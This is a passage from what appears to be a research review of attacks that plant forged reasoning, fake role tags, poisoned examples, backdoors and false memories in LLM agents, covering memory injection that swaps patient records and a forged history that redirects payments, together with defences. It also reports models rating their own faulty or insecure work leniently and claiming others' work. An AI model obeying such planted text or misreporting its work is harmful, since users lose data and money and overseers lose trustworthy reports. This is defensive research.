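Illendula and colleagues conclude that whether the attack works depends on the voice of the text, not the instruction. Their comparison doesn't isolate voice, because the text in a user's voice announces a challenge, while the copied reasoning contains a worked-out plan from a model that has already decided to go ahead. They concede that the model's own plan may have contributed. Comparing the two models' reasoning doesn't solve this, since each model produced its own plan, and MiniMax-M2.5 might have found its own easier to carry out.

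MiniMax-M2.5 had written the copied text itself, in another session, for someone who had asked for it. If the agent took the text for its own reasoning, it correctly identified the author but was mistaken about when and why the text was written.

### Style and tags as separate cues

Ye and colleagues found that style overrides tags, yet on MiniMax-M2.5 tags made attacks about five times as successful. Much of this conflict arises because the studies tested different kinds of tags. Ye and colleagues' forgeries contained no reasoning tags, and they succeeded despite the genuine tags that the software had put around the whole message or web page. Illendula and colleagues put fake tags inside the document, where an attacker controls them just as much as the style. A model can give too little weight to genuine tags and too much to fake ones. The wrapper experiment on gpt-oss-20b is consistent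 with this, because wrappers that imitated other models' user tags were among those with the highest Userness.

The studies' results still differ on how much effect style has alone. Without tags, copied reasoning succeeded in at most 10% of runs, while the untagged forgeries of Ye and colleagues had success rates of 56–70% against agents. Several differences could explain this gap. Ye and colleagues paired a fake user command with forged reasoning for why it was allowed, their attack needed only one upload, and they counted attempts. The models also differed, although untagged forgeries had succeeded 74% of the time against an earlier MiniMax model in the chat test.

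The effect of fake tags also varies between models. In 6,000 shorter runs, Illendula and colleagues asked three models for customer records that their system prompts told them to protect, and added a brief forged thought to each request. The fake tags raised the share of runs that leaked data from 3.8% to 13.4% on GLM-5.3-Flash and from 9.8% to 13.5% on Qwen3.8-27B. They made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, where 11.8% of runs leaked data without tags and 10.6% with them.

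Part of the variation may come from how software encodes the tags. A genuine tag usually includes a reserved token, a single symbol that ordinary text should never produce. If an attacker types the same characters, the software may convert them into that reserved token or into several ordinary ones. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) compared the two encodings on identical text, using forgeries that imitated system and user turns, not reasoning. Encoding the fake tags as ordinary tokens lowered attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four families of open models. On Qwen3-8B the drop was only 8 points, because the model recognised the fake turn from its text by reasoning about it. When the researchers suppressed its reasoning, the gap grew to 50 points. Illendula and colleagues don't report how their software encoded the fake tags, so MiniMax-M2.5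 may have received real reserved tokens.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) offers the most convincing way to reconcile the findings. It examines attacks in which a tool result impersonates the user, and distinguishes three rules a model might use to identify the source of a text.

| Rule | Misleading style only | Fake tags only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
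| Go by style and meaning | fooled | correct | fooled |
| Go by the latest tag, real or fake | correct | fooled | fooled |
| Go by the latest real tag | correct | correct | correct |

In ordinary conversations style and tags agree, so all three rules give the right answer and normal training does little to favour the safe one. Edelman and colleagues proved that even a two-layer network can follow the safe rule. They tested larger models by asking whether a given snippet had come from a tool. Misleading style hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake tags did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to style. The results depended on how the researchers worded the question, so they don't show that a model always relies on the same mixture of cues.

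Training against one cue did not protect against the other. Before training, misleading style and fake tags both fooled Qwen3.5-27B every time. After training against misleading style, it identified the source correctly in every new case of that kind, but in only 36% of cases with most kinds of fake tags and in none with fake versions of Qwen's own tags. After training against fake tags, it resisted all the new fake tags, but misleading style still fooled it every time. Ye and colleagues were right that models rely on cues an attacker can forge, but style is only one of them, and for some models it isn't the main one.

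### Tag stripping and other defences

The simplest defence is to strip role tags from outside text before the model reads it. Illendula and colleagues call this unreliable because some attacks work without tags. On MiniMax-M2.5, removing the tags prevented about four fifths of the successful attacks that used the model's own reasoning, a large gain for so little effort, but it did not help on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

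They also warn that stripping can move leaks of private data from the final answer into the chain of thought, where a filter on answers would miss them. Their evidence is that, without tags, a larger share of leaks appeared only in the reasoning. The leak rates support the warning on Qwen3.8-27B, where leaks that appeared only in the reasoning rose from 18 to 33 per 1,000 runs. But on GLM-5.3-Flash they fell from 19 to 11, and their share rose only because other leaks fell faster.

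Encoding fake tags as ordinary tokens has a similar effect to stripping them and leaves the text readable. The standard software option for this covers only tokens that a model's configuration declares as special. Zhan and colleagues found that the option misses the tags around tool calls or tool results in 255 of the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face. An attacker can also search for ordinary tokens that the model represents almost the same way as the reserved ones. The researchers found such substitutes for three of the four model families.

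Edelman and colleagues used role probes to detect attacks. The software that runs a model always knows which text came from a tool, so it can raise an alarm when the probe classifies part of that text as something else. Edelman and colleagues trained their probes on whole artificial conversations filled with random tokens, whereas Ye and colleagues had used single messages. The new probes caught more than 99% of the successful attacks on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B without a false alarm, and the best probe of the older kind did significantly worse. The method requires access to the model's hidden states, and it can't detect an attack that doesn't impersonate another role, such as one that plants a false fact on a web page.

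Illendula and colleagues suggest screening outside text for anything that reads like reasoning, which needs no such access. But if the model does the screening, it may come to doubt its own reasoning. Ye and colleagues argue that a model that can't use the source of reasoning to tell whether it is real or forged has to treat all such text with suspicion, including its own. It would then act less consistently on its own conclusions, and its chain of thought would explain its behavior less reliably.

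A similar problem could affect plans. Ye and colleagues observe that coding agents usually store their plans as tool text, which models learn to treat as disposable. They suggest giving plans a separate role so that agents keep to them, which might reduce the dropped steps that Oota and colleagues found. But if models recognised the new role by its style, an attacker could forge plans that carry more authority than forged plans do now.

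### Resistance in current models

Developers of frontier models now report low success rates for prompt injection, but these figures cover prompt injection in general rather than forged reasoning specifically. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in about 0.05% of direct attempts and 3.77% of indirect ones. OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol.

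Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, and Opus 5 then did better. The Decoder gives Opus 5's attack success rate as 2.0% after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

Edelman and colleagues got very different results when they combined a user's style with fake tags. On their own set of simple tasks, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 and 72.5% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacker's tasks came from the same pool as the user's, so most gave the model little reason to refuse. On AgentDojo, an existing benchmark with more suspicious tasks, Opus 5 gave the attacker's text about as much authority as the user's. It carried out 29.7% of the injected tasks and 28.6% of the same tasks when the real user asked.

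This attack depends on how tool results are formatted. Edelman and colleagues let the attacker insert any characters, but AgentDojo's default formatting alters some of them, which stopped the attack on Opus 5. With an attack adapted to another common format, the injected tasks again succeeded 84% as often as genuine requests. Developers' own software may well block such text before it reaches the model, which would explain some of the gap between these results and the developers'.

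Ye and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that closed frontier models mostly resist forged reasoning. The models seem to reject passages that don't sound like their own thinking. If so, they still judge by style, only more strictly. Such a check would be weak against the attack by Illendula and colleagues, which planted the target's real reasoning. That attack is harder on closed models because they usually hide their raw chain of thought, but Ye and colleagues obtained samples by prompting such models until some of it appeared in their answers.

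## Whether models recognise and favour their own plans

Agents may obey a corrupted plan because they mistake it for their own. This explanation holds only if models often fail to tell planted text from text they wrote, and are less critical of text that seems to be theirs. Researchers have tested both conditions, though mostly on answers, reasoning and code, and hardly at all on an agent's stored plan.

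### Edited chains of thought

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four open models: gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. The models first worked through multiple-choice questions on science and other subjects, along with problems from a maths competition. The researchers then altered some of the reasoning and returned it to the model as a prefill, which is text that someone places in the model's own turn. They used six kinds of edit, though not all of them in every test:

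- inserting one irrelevant sentence, about the Amazon rainforest
- deleting one step
- deleting the second half
- paraphrasing one step
- paraphrasing the whole passage
- replacing the passage with another model's reasoning on the same question

In the detection tests, the researchers altered half of the passages and warned the model that someone might have done so. Accuracy was usually only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and the difference was often not statistically significant. On the science and general questions, most models could not reliably tell that the second half of their reasoning was missing. Without the warning, they did no better than chance.

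The models also did about as well on other models' reasoning as on their own. If they could recognise their own reasoning, they should have done better on it. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models have only a general ability to spot odd reasoning. The main comparison used 200 questions, so it could have missed a small advantage.

In another test, the researchers told the models the type of edit and asked them to locate it. On the general questions, the models found the rainforest sentence in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but found a deleted or paraphrased step in only a few percent. When the researchers repeated one of the detection tests with a sentence that was relevant to the problem but did not follow from the previous step, accuracy fell well below 50%. A model that always answered "no" would score about 50%, so some of these errors were probably false alarms or answers that the scoring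 program could not read.

The planted steps that worked best on Agent-E were relevant to the user's task, so an attacker has no reason to insert unrelated text, such as a passage about the rainforest. These models also seem worst at noticing relevant insertions.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and planted preferences

Napa and colleagues could not test closed frontier models, because the developers don't let outsiders prefill the real chain of thought. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) partly got around this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* by planting reasoning inside a thinking tag in the visible reply. They call a model's ability to tell such text from its own output "prefill awareness".

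The researchers asked models to make trivial choices, such as between indie games and blockbuster games. They avoided harmful text because a model might refuse to continue it due to the harm, whether or not it recognised that the text wasn't its own. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in seven different wordings. They then planted text arguing for the other option in either a visible reasoning passage, the start of the answer, or an earlier reply. If the model went back to its usual choice, they counted this as resistance. Afterwards they asked the model whether all of its earlier text was its own, and counted "no" as detection.

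On planted reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 67.6% balanced accuracy, which averages the share of planted texts flagged and the share of genuine texts not flagged. It flagged no genuine texts, so it must have flagged about 35% of the planted ones.

| Where the planted text stood | Flagged | Flagged but followed | Resisted without flagging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
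| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

(All figures are shares of the texts that argued against Opus 4.5's usual choice.)

Recognising planted text and resisting it often did not go together. When the planted text was at the start of the answer, Opus 4.5 usually followed it, even if it later called the text foreign. It said so only when asked, after finishing the answer, so it may have recognised the text too late to affect what it wrote. When the planted text was in an earlier reply, the model more often returned to its usual choice but still claimed the text as its own.

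Four of the eight models in this test, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, flagged almost nothing. But the standard question asked for an immediate answer, and when Opus 4.5 could reason first, its balanced accuracy on planted reasoning rose to 96%. A warning in the system prompt also raised its resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on where the text was placed. With earlier replies, however, the warning also led it to change its answer needlessly in 12% of clean runs, up from 1%.

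Models rarely use this ability unprompted. In a separate test of 14 models, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant reply in an ordinary conversation. The best detector, Claude Opus 4.6, rated a replaced reply as more suspicious than a genuine one about 80% of the time. But when the user simply asked for more help, each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its responses. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the researchers replaced a reply with a passage about a programming tool. When asked how likely it was that someone had inserted the passage, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 100 out of 100, but when asked to carry on, it continued the original conversation without mentioning the passage.

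Nobody has asked an agent in the middle of a task whether its plan is genuine, so it is probably less protected against a corrupted plan than its performance under questioning suggests.

### Style, preference and formatting

When a model correctly denies writing a text, that doesn't show it can identify what it did write. In the main tests, each model had written the planted texts itself, as instructed, in another session. When a different model reworded these texts without changing their arguments, the odds of flagging them rose almost fivefold for Opus 4.5 and about 23-fold for Claude Haiku 4.5. Rewording made no difference to detection by Gemini 3 Flash.

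By contrast, when the researchers gave Opus 4.5 five of its own genuine replies to copy while writing the planted texts, its detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for planted reasoning and from 35% to zero for planted openings. When they rewrote the texts in pirate dialect, Opus 4.5 flagged 93% of them, but DeepSeek V3 flagged none of 2,076. Like the models that Ye and colleagues studied, the Claude models seem to rely heavily on style, while some other models don't use even style cues.

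Resistance depended instead on the model's preference. For every model, the odds of departing from a planted text were 6.5 to 32 times as high when the text argued against the model's usual choice as when it argued for it. Having another model reword the text had almost no effect on resistance. A model that goes back to its usual answer may therefore just be giving the answer it prefers, without any suspicion about where the planted text came from.

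This was clearest on questions about ethics and about the model's own conduct. Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of the planted reasoning on these questions, compared with 49% on the trivial ones, while its balanced accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance. In one case, the planted reply said it was wrong to wake a niece for school. Opus 4.5 reversed the verdict but treated the reply as if it were its own mistake, saying its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

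Wang and colleagues showed models transcripts in which an AI agent had seriously misbehaved, and Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of them. Preference also makes this figure hard to interpret. The researchers had no genuine transcripts of Opus 4.5 misbehaving in this way, so they could not measure how often it would disown bad behaviour that was its own.

The researchers' testing software had added tags to some messages from GPT-5.2. People viewing the transcripts couldn't see the tags, but Opus 4.5 could, and it sometimes cited them as evidence that the messages weren't its own. On chat transcripts, removing the tags cut its attribution rate from 34% to 10%.

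Some models also tended to claim successful work as their own. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown a bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5, it claimed to have written the fix and added, "I remember the whole thinking process."

We also can't assume that a model accurately explains how it reached a correct verdict. When Opus 4.5 flagged planted reasoning, it cited an odd structure in 97% of cases, mainly the visible thinking tag. But the paper's examples of Opus 4.5's genuine replies contain the same tag, and when the planted reasoning imitated the model's style, the model almost never detected it, even with the tag still in place. Much of the detection must therefore have depended on something other than the tag.

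### Recognition that models don't report

Models may register who wrote a text without being able to say so. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a signal in the entropy of a model's predictions. If *p*ᵥ is the probability that the model gives to token *v* as the next one, the entropy is

*H* = −Σᵥ *p*ᵥ log *p*ᵥ

It is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next and high when many tokens seem possible.

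Five open models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The effect was near zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. A version of Llama-3.1-70B not yet trained as an assistant didn't show the effect.

Part of the explanation is surprise, meaning how unlikely the latest token was under the model's previous prediction. A model usually writes words it predicted as likely, so surprise is usually low on its own text. When the researchers altered the internal representation of surprise in Llama-3.1-70B, entropy rose and fell with it.

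The model's stated verdict worked differently. In one test, researchers asked the same model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started its answer with "Haggis is". When asked later whether someone had supplied the opening, the model correctly said yes. The researchers then replaced its stored representation of the request with the one it forms when a user asks it to describe haggis. They left the answer unchanged, but the model now said no. Across five topics, the probability of a "yes" was between 56% and 99% before the replacement. Afterwards, it was below 1% on four topics and 16% on the fifth.

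The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer. It also worked entirely through parts of the model's internal state that don't represent surprise or entropy. Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model reaches its verdict only when asked, by comparing the answer with what it had intended to say in response to the request.

This could explain how models can react differently to their own text and still be no better at detecting changes to it, as Napa and colleagues found. It also suggests why a relevant planted step is hard to catch. If a model judges authorship by whether a text fits the request, it will accept a planted step that fits as its own. This link is a conjecture because the entropy experiments used older models and simple prompts, and did not test agents.

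Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, found a similar gap by tampering with answers while models were writing them. Every time one of 19 open models wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf". Measures of surprise and uncertainty rose in all 19 models after the swaps, but fewer than 0.1% of replies reported a substitution. Some models explained the odd word as their own doing. Gemma 3 27B said it had been "trying to be playful", and Qwen2.5-72B apologised for writing "Rowboat".

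These explanations resemble the way Opus 4.5 took the blame for the planted verdict about the niece. But the test was harsh, because the program kept replacing words while the model commented on them. Even a model that had noticed would have struggled to describe what was happening. Most replies became incoherent or fixated on the out-of-place word.

### How models rate their own work

The other half of the ownership claim is that models go easier on text that seems to be theirs. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested this with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They asked the models to rate code and other actions for correctness or risk, in three formats:

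1. In the neutral format, a user presents the action in a new conversation.
2. In the previous-turn format, the action stands in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
3. In the same-turn format, the model writes the action and rates it in a single reply.

A model shows self-attribution bias if it rates an action more favourably in either of the last two formats than in the neutral one. The comparison is useful because the action is the same in each format. A model that couldn't see a bug in its own code would miss it in the neutral format too.

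In one experiment, the models wrote patches for real software problems, and the projects' own tests showed which patches worked. The researchers used AUROC, the score Gupta and Tembey used for their detectors, to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. Here, AUROC is the chance that a random working patch gets a higher rating than a random faulty one.

The AUROC was 0.99 in the neutral format. It fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared in the model's previous turn and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. In other words, models rated a faulty patch above a working one in about 1 pair in 100 in the neutral format and about 11 in 100 in the same-turn format. The AUROC fell mainly because models rated their faulty patches higher, while their ratings of working patches changed less.

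Khullar and colleagues also used comments hidden in code to tell the model to do something insecure. When the model obeyed, they asked it whether to approve the patch it had written. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve the patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the neutral format and 0 when the leak was its own action. Shifts this large in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

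The bias was much weaker when the model had not written the text. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, its AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats that presented the patches as its own. That comparison changes the judge as well as whether the judge wrote the patches, so Sonnet 4 might just be a stricter reviewer. A wider comparison makes this less likely, because when each model rated its own patches and those of all the others, the inflation was concentrated in the ratings of its own.

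One exception was a set of computer-use scenarios that none of the models had written, where presenting a risky action as the model's own still lowered some risk ratings considerably. Results were mixed for essays on ethical questions, which were also written by others. Khullar and colleagues describe lenient shifts as more common, but seven of the ten models judged the essays more harshly on average when the essays appeared to be their own.

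### Telling a model that it wrote something

In these experiments, the position of the text and its real author mattered much more than any statement about who wrote it. Khullar and colleagues also told models in the neutral format either that they themselves had written an insecure patch or that another model had. A model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale, whichever it was told.

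Two other studies did find an effect of stated authorship. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) let seven models answer a multiple-choice question correctly and then showed them an argument for a wrong option. Each model had written its argument in a separate session, where it was instructed to defend that option. The models abandoned their correct answers 48.7% of the time on average when they weren't told who had written the argument, and 55.7% of the time when they were told they had written it earlier. The rate rose for all seven models, by amounts ranging from half a percentage point on Llama-3.1-8B to 18.7 points on Qwen3.5-4B. On GPT-5.1 it rose by 7 points.

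In the added sentence, Nikeghbal and colleagues also told the model that it had produced the argument when asked the same question. This is misleading, and it gives the model a reason to doubt its answer, because it seems to have answered differently before. They compared this version only with an anonymous one. A version that credited the argument to another model would have shown whether authorship mattered or any second opinion would have had the same effect.

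*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) describes an experiment with that kind of control. Models tended to stick to their earlier answer when they could see it, but this tendency largely disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model of similar size.

These results are compatible with those of Khullar and colleagues if authorship matters more for choosing between answers than for rating a piece of work. A model choosing between two answers can treat its earlier verdict as evidence, whereas a model rating code can look for the bug directly and gains little from knowing who wrote the code. An agent rereading its plan does some of both, so it is hard to say how much a label such as "your plan" would affect it.

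### Why the bias should favour induced plans

Khullar and colleagues did not test stored plans, but their findings suggest that an agent would be less critical of an induced plan when reviewing it in the same conversation, because the model wrote the plan itself. This self-attribution bias should be much weaker for an inserted plan in the attacker's own words, even when it appears where the agent's own plan belongs.

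That is awkward for the ownership claim, which is mainly about inserted plans. The bias is strongest when the agent correctly believes it wrote the plan and the problem comes from what it read beforehand. The insecure patches are close to an induced plan of this kind. Someone else's comments led the model to write them, and it then approved them more readily because they were its own.

A model may also keep to an induced plan because such a plan often rests on a false belief, which the model may defend even when the facts contradict it. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, gave small reasoning models a false belief about what the user had asked them to do. Even when the prompt restated the true request, the models almost always kept to the false task, and they sometimes dismissed the true request as the user's mistake.

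The two kinds of plan aren't completely distinct. For the previous-turn format, Khullar and colleagues took a patch the model had written in one session and copied it into the model's turn in another, and the bias persisted. An inserted plan might therefore benefit from some of the same bias if the attacker copied it from the target model's own output. Illendula and colleagues copied the target model's reasoning, but they put it in a document rather than in the model's turn.

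Whether a model favours its own plan also depends on where the agent's software puts the plan. If the plan returns to the model as a tool result or in a user's message, the review resembles the neutral format, in which the bias did not appear. Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the action and its transcript to a new context for review. For an agent, that would mean giving the plan to a fresh copy of the model as someone else's work. This removes the bias, but it would not catch a planted step that looks reasonable even to an impartial reviewer.

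### How far the ownership claim holds

An agent doesn't have to believe a plan is its own to carry it out, and believing so doesn't guarantee that it will. Dabirsiaghi's agents acted on forged approvals that they took for the user's words, and Opus 4.5 often followed an opening that it then identified as not its own. But on ethical questions, Opus 4.5 rejected most of the planted reasoning while treating it as its own error, and Oota and colleagues' agents dropped steps from plans they had written themselves.

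There is good evidence for a weaker version of the claim, that models usually don't notice planted text unless asked about it and can be less critical of it when it appears to be their own. The best evidence that apparent authorship affects actions still comes from Ye and colleagues' forged reasoning, which their role probes registered as the model's own. The evidence is weaker for stored plans. The detection experiments suggest that chained steps may succeed on Agent-E because they fit the request, regardless of whom the planner treats as their author.

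To settle this, researchers would need to run the control missing from the Agent-E experiments, in which the same step is credited to someone else. They would also need to vary who actually wrote the step. If agents carried it out equally often in every version, ownership would have little effect on whether they did so.

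## Plans copied from poisoned examples and memories

An agent can also pick up a bad plan from an example. Language models tend to continue whatever pattern they have just read, so a model that reads several solved tasks usually solves the next one the same way. Developers rely on this when they train agents on records of earlier tasks, put worked examples in the system prompt, or let an agent look up its own past work. An attacker who gets a bad example into any of these places can lead the agent to reason the same way about a new task. The resulting harmful plan is an induced plan because the model writes every step itself, often for a request the attacker has never seen.

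Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, describe how this works in an agent with a long-term memory. The agent stores each finished task as a pair (*q*, *R*), where *q* is the user's query and *R* is the reasoning that answered it. When a new query *q* arrives, the software finds the *k* stored queries most similar to it and puts those pairs first, so that the model reads

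(*q*₁, *R*₁), (*q*₂, *R*₂), …, (*q*ₖ, *R*ₖ), *q*

and then writes new reasoning that resembles the earlier examples. An attacker who controls some of those examples can influence the new reasoning without touching the user's request or a stored plan.

Examples in a system prompt work the same way, except that the developer chooses them in advance and the agent reads them on every task. Training examples affect the model's weights and leave no text in the context, so even a complete record of where each part of the context came from would show nothing wrong.

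### Poisoned training data

In *Watch Out for Your Agents!*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) trained backdoors into early agents based on Llama 2. A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when a trigger is present. Earlier backdoors in language models usually changed the final answer. The Thought-Attack keeps the answer correct and changes only how the agent reaches it.

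Yang and colleagues wanted the agent to use one tool, Translate_v3, for every translation task. An attacker who ran such a tool could read everything that passed through it. The training data contained 80 translation tasks, and three tools could do the work. The researchers varied the share of these examples that used Translate_v3 from none to all, then gave the agents 100 new translation tasks. The poisoned agents became more likely to call Translate_v3, and they completed about as many tasks as an agent trained without the poisoned examples.

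A reviewer would have trouble finding this attack in the data, since every poisoned example is a correct solution that uses a working tool, and only the proportion of examples using each tool is wrong. The size of the effect is also hard to judge, because the comparison agent had seen no examples with Translate_v3, whereas balanced data would use it in a third of them. Any agent trained on balanced data would therefore show some of the increase.

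Yang and colleagues report clearer numbers for two attacks that do change the outcome. They poisoned the training records of a shopping agent so that it would choose Adidas when a user wanted sneakers. In one version, the trigger was the word "sneakers" in the request, and the agent looked for Adidas from its first search. In the other, the agent searched normally, and the attack was triggered when Adidas products appeared in the results.

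| Poisoned examples | Trigger in the request | Trigger in the search results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 100% | 78% |

(Each cell gives the share of 100 test requests in which the agent showed the planted behaviour.)

The fifty poisoned examples made up 2.6% of the training data. Because the trigger is an everyday word, ordinary shoppers set off the backdoor without knowing it. The researchers tried a detector that looks for unusual internal states while the agent is thinking. With a threshold that rejected 5% of clean samples, it missed at least 95% of the poisoned ones. When the researchers specified which step to check, it still missed at least 83%.

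### Poisoned examples in the system prompt

An attacker can plant the same kind of example without training anything. In *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested a "Plan-of-Thought" backdoor, in which the attacker adds worked examples to an agent's system prompt. They assume the attacker writes prompts for developers as a paid service.

A normal worked example consists of a task, the steps of a plan and an action. A poisoned one also has a trigger in the task and an additional step at the end of the plan:

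[*q* + *t*, *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ᵣ, *p*\*, *a*\*]

Here *t* is the trigger, such as a short string of punctuation, *p*₁ to *p*ᵣ are the proper steps, *p*\* is the planted step, and *a*\* is the use of a tool that the attacker supplies. The planted step connects the trigger to the tool, much as the nearby restaurants connected a recipe to the user's address in the attack on Agent-E. When a later request contains the trigger, the agent tends to end its own plan with the planted step and the attacker's tool, but it works normally otherwise.

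| Model | Normal tasks completed | Plan-of-Thought backdoor | Poisoned memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 17.5% | 19.75% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 100% | 10% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66.5% | 57% | 1.85% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 95.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8% | 8.25% | 9.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0% | 4.75% | 4.9% |
| Average of all 13 models | 29.46% | 42.12% | 7.92% |

(The last two columns give attack success rates.)

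Results varied widely between models around the 42.12% average. Several models could hardly do the tasks even without an attack, so their low rates are weak evidence of security. Among the capable models, GPT-4o followed the poisoned examples every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in only 17.5% of cases even though it completed more of the normal tasks, so a model can evidently plan well without copying every plan it reads.

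The attacker also has to write part of the system prompt, add a tool to the agent's toolkit and get the trigger into the user's request. Poisoning plans in long-term memory requires less access, but it succeeded only 7.92% of the time in this benchmark. Much of the difference may be because an agent reads its system prompt on every task but sees a poisoned memory only if the software retrieves it.

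Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning*, survey later work on such backdoors. They distinguish attacks that give a model a hidden rule from attacks in which the model learns a faulty way of reasoning from examples and applies it to new tasks. They report that BadChain, which the Plan-of-Thought backdoor builds on, has a greater effect on models with stronger reasoning. Later attacks are harder to see. DarkMind puts the trigger inside the reasoning process, and ShadowCoT alters a model's internal attention so that it reasons coherently towards a wrong conclusion. BALD applies poisoned reasoning to systems that make driving decisions. According to Hu and colleagues, carefully inspecting the examples in a prompt limits the attacks that depend on them.

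### One patient's question, another patient's data

Memory poisoning had weak results in Agent Security Bench, but Dong, Xu and colleagues later designed an attack called MINJA that works much more often. The attacker needs only an ordinary user's access, and cannot see or edit the memory or change what other users ask.

Their main example is EHRAgent, a medical agent that answers questions about hospital patients by writing code to search a database. The attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data, which could lead to A receiving the wrong prescription. A model would have little reason to copy a stored example that simply answered a question about A by searching for B, because the switch would make no sense. The researchers therefore use bridging steps, general statements that make the switch look logical. Here the bridging step is that A's data is saved under B.

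1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a note claiming that A's data has moved to B's record.
2. The agent begins its reasoning with the bridging step and then searches for B. The software stores the query, including the note, together with this reasoning.
3. The attacker sends queries about A with shorter and shorter notes. The software retrieves the earlier records as examples, so the agent keeps writing the bridging step with less and less prompting.
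4. Eventually the attacker leaves the note out. The memory now holds ordinary questions about A, each followed by reasoning that turns to B.
5. Another user asks about A. The software retrieves the attacker's records because their questions are similar, and the agent copies the bridging step and fetches B's data.

Shortening the note matters because the software selects records by how similar their queries are to the new one. A query that still contained the note would be less similar to a normal question, so the software would select its record less often.

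The attacker can easily get the records stored. EHRAgent saved every finished task because its users can't easily tell whether an answer is right. RAP, a shopping agent in the same study, saved only tasks that had satisfied the user, but in this attack the attacker is the user who gives the feedback.

| Agent and switch | Model | Injection success | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EHRAgent, one patient for another | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
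| EHRAgent, one medication for another | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, one product for another | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, one product for another | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question-answering agent, wrong option | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Question-answering agent, wrong option | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

Dong and colleagues report that an average of 98.2% of injections succeeded, meaning that the agent wrote the intended reasoning in reply to the attacker's query. Later queries about the same patient, product or term produced the planted reasoning 76.8% of the time on average. On other queries the agents performed about as well as before, apart from the question-answering agent, whose accuracy fell by 10 percentage points.

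The patient example had the lowest success rate and depended most on how full the memory was. In a smaller test with three pairs of patients, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as other users' queries rose from 25 to 100 and the number of planted records stayed the same. The researchers suggest this happens because questions about different patients are short and look alike, so harmless records crowd out the poisoned ones. A busy hospital would have far more than 100 harmless records, although an attacker could also send more queries. In the same test, the success rate of the product attack on GPT-4o barely changed, from 98.9% to 97.8%.

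MINJA also assumes that all users share one memory. Dong and colleagues say this is common in existing agents and cite a ChatGPT setting called "Improve the model for everyone". That setting lets OpenAI use conversations for training, which is different from letting one user's agent retrieve another user's records. If each user had a separate memory, the attacker would have to take over the victim's account. The researchers point out that this is still easier than getting a developer's access to the system.

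If the attack succeeds, the agent itself will have written the poisoned records, so a log of the model's outputs would not expose them, as with any induced plan. Models are lenient towards their own work, which could also make the agent less critical of these records. Only a record of which user's session each memory came from would show where the false statement about patient A started.

### Forged history in ElizaOS

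The financial agents on ElizaOS do share memory between users. An agent there can talk to many people on Discord and X, and it keeps all their conversations in one database. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, used this to redirect a payment. (Patlan was also the first author of the Agent-E experiments.)

The attacker posted a message on Discord containing a made-up chat history, in which an administrator ordered the agent to send all transfers to the attacker's account and the agent agreed. The message ended with a harmless question about flowers. The real agent answered only that question, but the platform stored the whole message. Later, someone on X asked the agent to send a small amount to a different account. The agent read the stored history and paid the attacker instead.

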